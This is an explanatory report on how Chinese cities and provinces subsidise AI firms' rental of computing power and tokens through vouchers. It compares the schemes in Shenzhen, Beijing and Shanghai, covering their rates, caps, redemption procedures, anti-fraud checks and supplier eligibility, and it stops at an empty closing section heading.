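# Compute vouchers in China: how cities subsidise AI firms' access to computing power

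## What a compute voucher is and why Chinese cities offer it

A compute voucher (算力券) is a Chinese local government subsidy that covers part of what a company, university or research institute spends on renting computing power for artificial intelligence. Cities began offering them in 2023, and provinces have since followed. Some schemes give the user a credit that reduces the bill, while in others the user pays the data centre in full and the government later refunds part of the cost.

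Jiangxi, an inland province in the south-east, runs a refund scheme. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission's rules, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), in force since 6 August 2026, define the voucher as a policy tool to support renting "advanced computing", meaning AI computing and supercomputing. Jiangxi refunds at most 20% of the rent, up to 1 million yuan (about $148,000) per user in a year. A user first registers on the province's dispatch platform, a government-backed system that lists computing from many suppliers and matches it to users, and uploads its rental contract. After using the computing and paying the bill, it can file a claim with proof of both. The provincial big data centre checks the papers, the commission and other departments review them again, and the province publishes the outcome so that others can object before it pays. Chinese officials call this checking and paying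 "redemption" (兑现).

Jiangxi also requires the user and supplier to be unrelated, as do Shanghai and Beijing. This stops a data centre from renting to its own subsidiary and collecting the subsidy. If approved claims exceed the year's budget, Jiangxi lowers the rate, so an applicant cannot be sure of the full 20% when it signs the rental contract.

### Renting chips, and the units involved

AI developers rent computing power because owning the hardware is expensive and their needs are uneven. Training a large model means adjusting its internal numbers using a mass of data. This can occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks, after which the developer may need far fewer. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes fewer chips at a time but continues as long as the model has customers. A developer that buys chips also has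 to find a building, electricity, cooling and engineers. A start-up can avoid all of this by renting time from a cloud company or from an intelligent computing centre (智算中心), the Chinese term for a data centre built around AI chips.

Chinese policy documents state the size of such a centre in petaflops, often shortened to P. One petaflops is a quadrillion calculations per second. A thousand petaflops make an exaflop, or a quintillion calculations per second, as the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* explains. For AI, the count usually refers to calculations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than those used in much scientific computing but quicker to process, so figures are hard to compare unless they state the number format. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization set a target of 1,000 petaflops at 16-bit for its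 public computing platform by the end of 2023. Nationally, installed AI computing capacity, some of which may stand idle, had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

A firm that only wants to use an existing model is billed in a different unit, the token, which is the word or fragment of a word that language models use to process text. The firm's software sends a request to a model on the supplier's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the firm pays for the tokens in both the request and the model's response. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, gave the token its official Chinese name, 词元, and described it as a "settlement unit" between AI suppliers and buyers. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*,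 a June 2026 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, recounts the announcement.

### Scarce chips and the first vouchers

In 2023 and 2024 it became difficult for small Chinese firms to rent computing power. US export controls restricted China's access to Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training large models, and the Chinese cloud companies that had stockpiled such chips kept most of them. Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, which summarises a Financial Times report of March 2024, names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies that limited rentals and reserved their Nvidia processors for internal use and important clients. Two unnamed Alibaba Cloud employees told the Financial Times that the company had passed most of its advanced GPUs to other units of the Alibaba group, and an unnamed AI founder said that cloud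 providers had cancelled contracts to "hog the GPUs for themselves". In the same week as the report, Cao Peng, who ran the cloud unit of the online retailer JD.com, publicly called finding domestic sources of computing power a pressing national issue.

By then some localities had started to subsidise rental. In August 2023 Chengdu, in the south-west, announced vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year for universities, small technology firms, research organisations and computing intermediaries. The vouchers gave access to the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Centre and the city's national supercomputing centre. OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (2023) called the scheme the first of its type in China.

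Chengdu is the earliest clear case of a city announcing a voucher budget, but whether its vouchers were the first depends on what counts as a voucher. The Nanjing Intelligent Computing Centre also issued "compute vouchers" in 2023, but its general manager told Modern Express, a Jiangsu newspaper, that they resembled trial passes. Each was good for 24 to 96 hours, and the centre gave out at least 2,400 hours a week. Free hours like these attract customers to a computing centre, and users don't need to show an invoice to a government office to get them.

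The Financial Times report made the idea known abroad. It found that at least 17 city governments, including Shanghai, the largest, had pledged vouchers typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 (roughly 1 to 2 million yuan). English-language articles still repeat these numbers, which describe pledges from the first year or so of the policy. The sums on offer have since changed a good deal. In August 2026, for instance, Beijing offered eligible companies up to 20 million yuan towards computing rental, according to *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) in the Global Times.

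The policy also spread from cities to provinces. Modern Express reported that Guizhou was issuing vouchers by early 2024, as were the cities of Wuhan, Wuxi and Qingyang. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* that Henan and Shandong were issuing them too. In 2026, Fujian invited applications for a subsidy on purchases of computing services, one of five headings in the Fujian Department of Industry and Information Technology's *关于开展2026年省级人工智能项目申报工作的通知* (2026). City schemes can exist alongside provincial ones. Jiangxi's rules, for example, encourage localities with the means to write their own.

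A voucher lowers the price one user pays for computing but does not add chips to the market. Silicon UK noted at the time that chips would remain scarce with or without the subsidy. When every suitable chip is already rented, some of the money may only help one start-up outbid another. *From Vouchers to Visas*, an analysis by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, adds that the usual sums are enough to train small, specialised models or offset inference costs, but fall far short of what a large general-purpose model needs.

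### National encouragement, local money

The central government's main computing programme, Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算), addresses the supply of computing power. It began in February 2022 with plans for eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Global Times' *China introduces new policies to ramp up development of computing power technology* (2023). The programme was a response to regional differences. About 80% of China's working data centres were in or near the big eastern cities, where users are plentiful but running costs are high, while the west had cheaper land, more renewable energy and a cooler climate, according to Huanqiu's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023).

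In December 2023 five authorities, including the National Data Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), released a plan to join these centres into one national computing network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) gave the end of 2025 as the date for a preliminary version. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, this plan was the first national guidance to encourage compute vouchers. Tom's Hardware dates the introduction of vouchers to a December 2024 policy on data labelling, although the same article mentions Chengdu's 2023 pilot, which predates both policies.

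Central government support has since become more explicit. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on affordable computing for small and medium-sized firms, aiming to make the service broadly accessible by the end of 2028. *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* (Cheng, 2026) describes the ministry's proposals, which include billing by use or by token and "computing power banks", where a company deposits idle capacity and withdraws it later. Firms are to receive vouchers through existing service platforms for small businesses, and the ministry encourages local authorities to simplify application and redemption. In a September plan for the software industry, the ministry also urged good use of compute vouchers to lower software firms' costs, as National Business Daily's *工信部：强化软件企业算力服务支撑* (2026) reported.

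Neither report mentions a central fund for vouchers. Jiangxi pays for them from its own special funds for the digital economy and industrial development. In Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, the government's *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) set aside up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year for AI computing subsidies. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's guide for applicants, *算力券政策申报说明*, excludes firms that have received "other" city-level funds for AI computing in the same period, which implies that the voucher is also city money. Local budgets therefore pay for the vouchers that national policy encourages, which helps to explain why rates, caps and conditions differ so much between places.

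### Other subsidies with similar names or aims

The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2026 call for applications, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, lists three vouchers. The compute voucher covers the cost of renting AI computing power, but not storage, networking or security services. The model voucher (模型券), which the city also calls a Token voucher, covers the cost of using another company's model through an API or installing one on the user's own systems. The corpus voucher (语料券) helps pay for data used to develop models and AI agents.

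All three subsidies go to users, while others go to whoever builds or runs a data centre. The Xiamen government's *厦门市促进人工智能产业发展若干措施* (2023) combines both kinds. The city promised to seek lower electricity prices for qualifying AI data centres and to give grants for new or expanded centres of at least 100 petaflops. It also promised to provide affordable computing to developers, the only one of these measures that resembles a voucher.

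Cities subsidise the building of computing centres in several ways. Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen, offers 5% of the previous year's investment in computing centres and dispatch platforms that cost 100 million yuan or more, up to 20 million yuan in total (Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau, *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, 2024). Hangzhou instead subsidises the interest on construction loans, by up to 1.5 percentage points (Hangzhou government, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施*, 2024). The next clause of the same document expands the city's compute vouchers. Building subsidies may eventually lower the price of renting computing power, but AI developers cannot claim them.

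Cheap electricity also benefits the operator, and it can help promote domestic chips. According to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*, local governments cut energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres after a ban on buying Nvidia's AI chips raised power costs for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A subsidy for buying Chinese chips goes to the company that will own them, whereas a voucher user owns none of the hardware. A city may still favour data centres with Chinese chips when it decides which providers a voucher covers.

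### From renting chips to buying tokens

During 2026 local governments began to subsidise the use of models more widely. In the spring, Wuhan's Jiang'an district introduced token vouchers worth 10 million yuan a year, and in July the city of Yangzhou announced a scheme of the same size, Chen reported. In September Hubei, the province around Wuhan, decided to raise the subsidy rate of its compute vouchers and extend them to model and token services. The stated aim was to make computing more affordable for small firms and research teams, according to Yicai's *湖北：发放“算力券”提升补贴比例* (2026).

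Jiangsu followed in October with a "token voucher", a corpus voucher and a model voucher. Xu (2026) sets out the terms in *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”*. The token voucher can refund up to half of what a user pays for AI computing services, with provincial and city money counted together and a limit of 5 million yuan per user. Despite its name, it still covers chip rental, and it applies to training, inference and AI agents. Jiangsu's model voucher has little in common with Shanghai's, despite the shared name. It refunds 30% of research and development spending, up to 1 million yuan, to organisations whose own generative AI service has completed national registration.

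The change matters most to firms that use models but never train them. Take a small exporter that wants a model to draft replies to its customers. It could rent a server with AI chips and install a model, but it would also pay for the hours when no letters arrive. It is more likely to call a model through an API and pay for the tokens it uses. A token subsidy would cover that bill, whereas a voucher restricted to chip rental, like Beijing's in the 2026 guide, would not.

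There are far more such bills than in 2024. Chen cites a People's Daily count showing that China's average daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, explain part of the growth. The Jamestown article cites a Chinese financial firm's estimate that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot session, and it links the surge to a new "compute shortage" and rising cloud prices. China Daily's *New initiative helps SMEs better leverage AI agents* (2026) reports that participants at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 discussed making tokens as cheap and easy to use as water or electricity.

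Local governments still subsidise chip rental. Jiangsu's token voucher also covers it, Hubei added tokens to an existing compute voucher, and Shanghai funds both separately. But some of the money now takes a different route. Firms with rental vouchers buy from data centres, while firms with token vouchers buy from model suppliers, which then have to find the chips.

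## How the subsidy is paid in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing

All three cities call their subsidies for rented computing vouchers, but only Shenzhen's works like one. A Shenzhen company gets an approval document from the city and uses it to cover part of its bill, and the data centre then claims that part from the government. In Beijing, the user normally pays for the computing first and then claims a partial refund. Shanghai also pays after use, but either the user or the supplier can file the claim.

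### Shenzhen

Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau issues training vouchers (训力券). Its *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) sets out the terms for the October and November 2025 round. Companies, universities and research institutes based in the city can apply if they spend at least 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) a year on renting AI computing. The voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or up to 60% for a company less than a year old. Each user can receive at most 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in vouchers a year, and unredeemed vouchers from the previous year count towards this limit.

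The user first signs a contract with a listed provider, a computing supplier that the city has approved to accept vouchers. The contract must describe the work and state the price. Vouchers cover training, but they cover inference only when it is used to test the interim results of training, so a company can't use a voucher to run a finished chatbot for its customers.

The user then applies online with the contract, an audited financial report and a tax certificate. It must also show the qualifications of the project leader and two main team members, and prove that they work full-time in Shenzhen. The bureau checks the papers, commissions a further check and publishes the proposed awards for comment. This should take no more than 60 working days. Successful applicants receive an approval document, which is the voucher.

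Once the provider has delivered the computing and the user has paid its own share, the provider applies for the rest. The bureau's 2026 redemption guide, for a round held in March and April, requires the provider to submit invoices, bank records of the user's payment, records of the service and evidence of what the training produced. After a second review, which can also take up to 60 working days, the city pays the provider from its research and development fund.

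The provider may receive less than the voucher's face value, because the city applies the 50% or 60% limit to the final bill. Under the 50% limit, if a user holds a 5-million-yuan voucher for a 10-million-yuan contract but uses only 8 million yuan of computing, the provider can redeem at most 4 million. The provider can redeem only once per contract, and a voucher expires when its contract does.

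Shenzhen's scheme was smaller at first. The bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) limited each user to 3 million yuan a year, and companies larger than medium-sized to 2 million. Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策* (2025) reported that Lin Yi, head of the city's AI industry office, announced vouchers of up to 10 million yuan at a press conference in February 2025.

The 2024 voucher also covered AI model services, including API calls, but the current one does not. Shenzhen now has a separate model voucher for these. Under the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's rules, it covers up to 30% of the cost, normally up to 1 million yuan a year and never more than 2 million. The user redeems this voucher and receives the money, so Shenzhen runs both kinds of scheme under similar names.

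The May 2026 application round brought little change. The bureau's checklist for the round adds a third batch of listed providers, whose contracts must date from 14 November 2025 or later. It still excludes projects that have already received more than half of the contract's value from other public computing subsidies. The checklist does not cover rates or caps, but the redemption guide issued two months earlier used the same figures of 50%, 60% and 10 million yuan.

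### Beijing

Beijing describes its voucher as an "after-the-fact subsidy" (事后补贴). The Beijing bureau's 2026 guide divides applicants into four tracks, and a company can apply under only one. The last column below shows the contract size at which the cap starts to reduce the subsidy, assuming the city pays the full rate.

| Track | Maximum rate | Cap (yuan) | Cap applies above (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
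| 1. New-type research institutions | 50% | 30 million | 60 million |
| 2. Industry and software projects | 20% | 5 million | 25 million |
| 3. Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million | 5 million |
| 4. Newly registered models | 10% | 300,000 | 3 million |

The highest rate goes to "new-type research institutions" (新型研发机构), a Chinese policy category for research bodies that operate more flexibly than traditional state institutes. To qualify, they must work on robotics and other embodied AI, AI for science, agents, or "world models", which predict how an environment will change.

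Companies can enter the industry and software track if the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shortlisted them for its 2025 AI innovation tasks, or if their project fits one of two city plans for applying AI. Their computing contracts must total at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), which rules out most small start-ups. Contracts totalling 20 million yuan qualify for at most 4 million yuan, and the subsidy stops growing at 25 million. A small company with a new model is more likely to qualify for the last track, which covers models and agents registered with the authorities since the start of 2026 and pays each company at most 300,000 yuan (about $44,000).

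None of these caps matches the 20 million yuan that the Global Times reported for Beijing in August 2026. That figure may belong to a later or separate programme.

The 2026 guide covers computing delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026. An applicant submits the full contract, an invoice or proof of payment, and platform records showing what it ordered and used. The supplier must confirm in writing how much computing it rented out and when. The applicant must also declare every other computing subsidy it has sought for the contract, including any not yet paid, because support from all levels of government may not exceed 50% of the verified cost. A research institution that receives the full 50% from the city therefore cannot also receive a district subsidy for the same contract.

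Beijing is testing a procedure for open-source developers called "免申即享", roughly "benefit without applying". A developer publishes its project on one of several named platforms, including the clouds of Baidu and Alibaba, and a city agency, the Beijing Digital Economy Promotion Centre, chooses which projects to support. The platform then submits the contracts and usage records on the developer's behalf, and the developer receives the money after a check.

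### Shanghai

Shanghai plans four application rounds in 2026. The city commission's notice sets the first for 8 to 27 May and the others for the first month of each quarter. A company can apply alone, or its computing supplier can apply through the city's dispatch platform. A company in one of the city's AI towns, which are districts set aside for AI businesses, can also apply through the town's operator. Tenants of the "large model ecosystem space", an AI business hub, must file their own claims for its rental subsidy. District officials check the claims before the commission sees them.

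The notice does not specify who receives the money when the supplier applies. The supplier could charge the user a reduced price and keep the subsidy, much as in Shenzhen, or pass the money on to the user afterwards.

A company applying alone needs a report from an outside accounting firm. The report template lists rent by supplier and chip model, with columns for the amounts billed and already paid. The auditor attaches contracts, settlement statements and bank slips. If the company is a general taxpayer under China's value-added tax, the auditor approves the amount before tax, so the subsidy is calculated on slightly less than the invoice total.

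The company also has to account for how it used the chips. The commission's form includes a filled-in sample, in which a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, giving it at most 11,520 chip-days of computing. Each training job has its own line with its start and end times. The first job ran on 72 Nvidia A800 chips for 50.88 days, or 3,663 chip-days, while another job used the remaining 56 chips for part of the same period. The five jobs used 10,190.05 chip-days in total, or 88.46% of what the company rented.

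The chips in the sample were idle for the other 11.54%. This doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, since engineers stop jobs to fix errors and prepare data between runs. According to its heading, the form is used to verify and calculate the subsidy, so low use could reduce the payment, but the notice doesn't set a minimum level of use or include a formula.

The notice also doesn't state a rate or cap. Under the city's AI measures of July 2025, Shanghai pays up to 30% of the rent. The city and a district together can pay up to 100% for at most one year, with priority for young and small companies. Qualifying companies in the AI towns can get compute vouchers worth 1 million yuan (about $148,000) that cover their whole computing cost. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), gives only the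 30% rate in its item on computing.

Some companies' subsidy rates depend on a recommendation. The 2026 notice includes a template letter for tenants of the large model ecosystem space, in which the operator vouches for the company and proposes what percentage of its rent the city should cover.

The July 2025 measures cap the model and corpus vouchers at 5 million yuan each but set no general cap for computing. Separate policies for particular industries do have limits:

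- Shanghai's manufacturing measures of July 2026 offer up to 40 million yuan for renting computing to develop and use industrial models and agents, a figure that Yicai Global (2026) also reported. They give no percentage.
- The city's advertising measures of September 2025 encourage districts that can afford it to cover up to 30% of a digital advertising company's computing rent, to a limit of 20 million yuan a year.

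The 40 million yuan limit is therefore for industrial AI, and a company training a medical model, for example, can't assume it applies.

### The same contract in three cities

Suppose a company signs a contract to rent 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) of computing power, excluding tax, uses all of it, meets all the conditions and receives the highest subsidy rate available to it.

| City | Subsidy at the full rate (yuan) | After the cap (yuan) | Share of the contract |
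|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 15 million (50%) | 10 million | 33% |
| Beijing, industry and software track | 6 million (20%) | 5 million | 17% |
| Shanghai, standard city rate | 9 million (30%) | 9 million | 30% |

For a 30-million-yuan contract, Shenzhen's 10-million-yuan cap reduces its advertised 50% subsidy to a third of the contract's value. The same cap applies to companies less than a year old, even though their 60% rate would otherwise give them 18 million yuan. Shanghai's 30% rate provides up to 9 million yuan for the same contract, and its maximum subsidy exceeds Shenzhen's for contracts above roughly 33 million yuan. For a 10-million-yuan contract, Shenzhen is more generous, offering up to 5 million yuan compared with Shanghai's 3 million.

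In Beijing the size of the subsidy depends mostly on the applicant's track. For the same contract, a new-type research institution could receive 15 million yuan, while a company with a newly registered model would get 300,000 yuan, or 1% of its bill.

The Beijing figure also depends on the supplier delivering all the computing within the guide's 205-day period. If the contract ran for a full year at a steady rate, only about 16.8 million yuan of computing would fall inside that period. The subsidy would then be roughly 3.4 million yuan, or 11% of the contract, unless a later round covered the remaining months.

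### Who waits for the money

The cash a start-up needs upfront often matters as much as the final price. Under Beijing's refund, the company in the example needs 30 million yuan to get 5 million back. The refund on rent paid in September 2025 would arrive in 2026 at the earliest. A company that can't afford the full rent can't benefit from a refund unless it borrows the money. However, Beijing accepts an invoice in place of proof of payment, so a company whose supplier lets it pay later could apply before settling the bill.

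In Shenzhen the same company needs 20 million yuan, and the provider waits for the other 10 million. To receive it, the provider has to deliver the computing, wait for a redemption round to open and then wait for the review to finish. A large cloud company can cope with this delay more easily than a small data centre, which may ask for a higher price in return.

The Shenzhen user still takes a risk, because it has to sign the contract before the city decides on the voucher. The October 2025 round accepted contracts signed as early as December 2024, so some applicants had probably begun training long before they knew whether they would get a voucher. The city also limits the total it gives out each year, so a company that meets every condition can still get nothing.

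Shanghai's quarterly rounds should shorten the wait for companies that apply alone, although they still have to pay for the audit. The dispatch platform may help more. It lets companies use computing first and pay later, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). How much this helps a start-up depends on whether the bill arrives before or after the subsidy.

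### Guarding against false claims

Like Jiangxi, all three cities refuse to subsidise computing that a company rents from a related party.

Beijing defines related parties in more detail than Shanghai or Shenzhen. The user and supplier may not own any share of each other, even indirectly, or have directors, supervisors or senior managers in common. They also may not agree to share revenue or risk, and neither may be subordinate to the other in an administrative or business hierarchy. This last condition could disqualify a research institute that rents from a data centre run by its parent body, even if neither owns shares in the other.

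Shenzhen has tightened its wording on investment, ownership and similar ties. The bureau's *2025年度第三批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2025) ruled out only those that "affect fair and impartial market transactions", so applicants could argue that a particular tie did no harm. The 2026 redemption guide rules out all such ties. Shenzhen also bars listed providers from claiming vouchers for themselves. Shanghai's notice requires an unrelated supplier but does not define "unrelated".

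A ban on deals between related parties does not stop two independent companies from agreeing on an inflated price and splitting the extra subsidy. Beijing requires the unit price to be in line with the market. Shenzhen and Shanghai ask for bank records, which show that the user paid the supplier but not whether some of the money came back by another route.

Usage logs help officials detect contracts for computing that nobody used. In Shanghai, an applicant must bring the original electronic logs to the review, along with software to search them. Reviewers can pick any line of the form and ask to see the matching record, and the start and end times must agree to the second. In Shenzhen, the bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025) requires that the provider's platform be able to log how much computing each customer uses.

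Logs can show that a job kept 72 chips busy for 50 days, but a pointless job would leave much the same record as a useful one. This is presumably why Shenzhen also asks for interim results and Shanghai asks for a description of what each model achieved. These reports are harder to judge than a timestamp, and the cities rely partly on the threat of punishment. An applicant that breaks Beijing's rules must return the whole subsidy within six months of the city demanding it. Shenzhen can bar offenders from public research funding for a set period.

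## Which data centres gain customers

The rules for compute vouchers only partly support the common claim that the vouchers send AI companies to state-backed data centres. Neither Shenzhen nor Beijing requires the supplier to be state-owned, and Shanghai encourages even state-owned companies to rent computing power from private companies. Depending on the scheme, the rules restrict where a supplier operates, how much computing power it has, which government list or platform it has joined, or which chips it uses. Private cloud companies can meet all these conditions, and state ownership doesn't guarantee that a data centre will.

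The table compares four schemes. Two are in Beijing, which added a "compute innovation voucher" (算力创新券) for small technology companies in June 2026 and first issued it in September, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026). The north-eastern province of Liaoning began its scheme in October, according to Yicai's *辽宁省算力券政策落地* (2026).

| Scheme | Minimum capacity | Local presence | List or platform | Chips |
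|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen training voucher | 300 petaflops | Company or branch in the city | City list of providers | No condition |
| Beijing compute voucher | None stated | None stated | Named platforms, for open-source projects only | No equipment that national authorities call unsafe or advise against |
| Beijing compute innovation voucher | 300 petaflops | Able to serve users in Beijing | City platform for shared research facilities | Domestic chips encouraged |
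| Liaoning compute voucher | 50 petaflops | None reported | Provincial computing platform | None reported |

### Getting onto Shenzhen's list

Companies can use Shenzhen vouchers only at data centres that the city has listed. To be listed under the Shenzhen bureau's 2025 guide for providers, a supplier needs a national telecom licence to run a data centre or provide internet access. It also needs at least 300 petaflops of computing power at 16-bit precision, a system that logs each customer's use, and a clear list of services and charges. It must be a legal entity in Shenzhen or the local branch of a larger organisation. The guide has no condition on ownership and no limit on the number of providers.

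Because a branch is enough, a cloud company from Beijing or Hangzhou can join without moving its headquarters. The size requirement of 300 petaflops is harder to meet. In August 2026 a procurement form from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, specified AI processors capable of at least 0.28 petaflops each. A provider would need about 1,070 processors of that speed to qualify, which excludes private and state-owned companies with only a few racks of chips to rent out.

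A data centre could meet Liaoning's minimum of 50 petaflops with only about 180 such processors. It would be small by the standards of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) estimates that centres with hundreds of petaflops can run models, fine-tune them and train small ones. Training a large general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. A company with a Liaoning voucher may therefore find that some eligible suppliers are too small for its work.

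Shenzhen has admitted providers in three batches, so the early ones could offer customers voucher-eligible contracts sooner. According to the bureau's 2026 checklist, a contract with a first-batch provider can qualify if signed on or after 9 December 2024. For the third batch, the earliest signing date is more than 11 months later. The 2026 redemption guide also requires the provider to have been on the list when it delivered the computing.

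These conditions determine only who can compete for subsidised contracts. Even without a rule in their favour, state-owned providers could still win most of the business in Shenzhen through lower prices or better connections.

### Joining a government platform

A government can run a dispatch platform without owning the machines on it. Guangzhou, for example, launched a platform in April 2026 to connect local computing resources with users, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou unveils first-of-its-kind computing platform* (2026).

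Liaoning requires suppliers to register on its provincial platform, while Shanghai relies more on persuasion. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and communications regulator invited suppliers to connect to two platforms, one for the city and one for the wider Yangtze River Delta. Under their notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), any organisation established in Shanghai that can build and run computing infrastructure is eligible. A supplier must report the type and amount of computing it has and serve the city's users reliably, normally for at least a year. In return, the authorities offer to introduce it to customers and recommend its services. Suppliers that perform well may also receive funding or other policy support.

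The invitation does not mention vouchers, and a Shanghai company can apply for its subsidy without using the dispatch platform. But companies that apply alone have to pay for the audit, which gives small ones a reason to prefer suppliers on the platform.

In Beijing, most voucher applicants can rent from any unrelated supplier whose computing meets the city's requirements. Only the open-source track names specific platforms. For that track, the Beijing bureau's 2026 guide lists the clouds of Baidu, Alibaba, Kingsoft and ByteDance (under its Volcano brand), all private companies. It also lists the city's own computing platform, a supplier called Beilong Super Cloud, and two sites where developers share open-source projects. The track therefore steers customers largely towards private companies, and the sums are small.

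### Which chips qualify

Beijing's main voucher is the only one of the four with a published ban on certain equipment. It doesn't cover computing on equipment that national authorities have explicitly called a security risk or advised against using. The guide doesn't list specific chips or manufacturers, so the ban can widen whenever a national authority issues a new warning.

The clause seems most likely to apply to Nvidia's chips, which Chinese companies have reportedly been banned from buying. It is less clear whether it covers Nvidia chips that a data centre already owns, because a ban on buying a chip is not the same as advice against using it, and officials' private instructions to companies may not count as explicit statements. Even so, a company that wants to be sure of its subsidy has a reason to rent Chinese chips.

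The guide also requires the rented computing to meet the standards in Beijing's infrastructure plan for 2024 to 2027, but does not list those standards. *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*, a South China Morning Post article, describes what appears to be an early draft of this plan. The draft proposed subsidising companies that buy domestic GPUs to provide computing services, in proportion to their investment, and aimed to make the city's AI computing infrastructure self-sufficient by 2027. It did not state how much Beijing would pay.

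Together, the purchase subsidy and the voucher could shift demand towards Chinese chips. If the purchase subsidy lets data centres rent out these chips for less, users may choose them on price, and the voucher lowers the bill further.

Other schemes have looser rules on chips. Beijing's compute innovation voucher encourages but does not require suppliers to use domestic chips and software. Shenzhen's guide has no chip condition. Shanghai's 2026 application form comes with a completed sample in which the company rents Nvidia A800s, so the city evidently did not expect applicants to avoid Nvidia.

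National procurement rules may influence state-backed data centres more than private ones. In 2026 China's technology security bodies certified nine domestic AI chips for state procurement, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. The list includes chips from Huawei, Alibaba and five other companies, but none from Cambricon or Kunlunxin, two prominent Chinese designers. It applies to state purchases, not to voucher users. But if state-backed centres buy chips on the list while private ones keep their Nvidia chips, a city that later restricted its vouchers to certified chips would favour state-backed centres, even if its rules did not mention ownership.

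### Ownership, and who keeps the subsidy

The claim about state-backed centres fits some early schemes better than the current ones. Chengdu's 2023 vouchers, for example, gave access to two named facilities, one of them a national supercomputing centre. By contrast, Yicai's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴* (2026) reports that an August 2026 action plan from Shanghai's Development and Reform Commission urges universities, research institutes and state-owned companies to use computing built by businesses of all kinds, including private ones. This passage of the plan sets no quota, so public institutions can still rent from the suppliers they know.

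State-backed suppliers are also expanding. Cailian Press's *国资下场，“十五五”剑指80000P，深圳福田算力跑出“加速度”* (2026) reports state investment in computing in Futian, a district of Shenzhen, and a target of 80,000 petaflops under the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The target is more than 260 times the minimum capacity for a listed provider.

It can be hard to tell which centres are state-backed. National rules limit the computing centres that local governments and state-owned companies can build, but Liaowang, a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua, found that some places have got round them (*警惕算力招商内卷*, 2026). In some cases a private company leads the project and helps the local government attract AI businesses, so sorting centres by registered owner would miss the government's role. In others, a state-owned company buys servers and rents them out without building a centre of its own, so a list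 of state-owned buildings would not include those servers.

Winning customers doesn't necessarily make a centre profitable. The head of a local state-owned company told Liaowang that a main task of its computing centre was to help the government attract businesses. Private operators were unwilling to supply computing at the low prices the government wanted, so the company had to. Its income covered running costs but not depreciation, the loss in value of its equipment over time, and the government's subsidies went only to users.

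This account comes from one unnamed manager, who has an interest in asking for more support, but the problem is plausible. Suppose a centre rents out computing for 1 million yuan and the city later refunds the user 300,000 yuan. The centre still earns 1 million. If the computing costs 1.2 million to provide, including depreciation, the centre loses 200,000 yuan with or without the voucher. The voucher helps the centre only if it brings in customers for machines that would otherwise be idle.

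A private supplier is freer to refuse unprofitable contracts or, when computing is scarce, to raise its price because it knows its customers have vouchers. If it raises its price, it keeps part of the subsidy. Vouchers could therefore bring state-owned centres more customers while raising the profits of private ones.

### Idle machines and scarce computing

Cities have a reason to steer demand, since some have paid for centres that lack customers. CAICT's 2025 report found large differences in how heavily AI computing centres were used, and singled out those led by local governments or state-backed platforms as needing to deliver more value. Liaowang reported that a large computing centre in one unnamed place had local demand for less than a third of its capacity. Customers elsewhere may have used the rest, but a voucher limited to local companies would do little to fill it.

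Yet in 2026 other companies were complaining of a compute shortage. Shortages can exist alongside idle chips because computing capacity is not interchangeable. A centre with 500 chips cannot take on a training job that needs 5,000 closely connected ones. Software written for Nvidia's chips must also be adapted before it runs well on Huawei's. In *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), CAICT names three obstacles: incompatible hardware spread across regions, slow network connections, and poor matching between suppliers and users.

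A dispatch platform can help match users to centres by showing which ones have suitable chips available. A voucher only changes the price. If a company rents unsuitable chips because a voucher makes them cheap, the centre looks busier, but the company may spend the savings on adapting its software.

### Local vouchers and the national network

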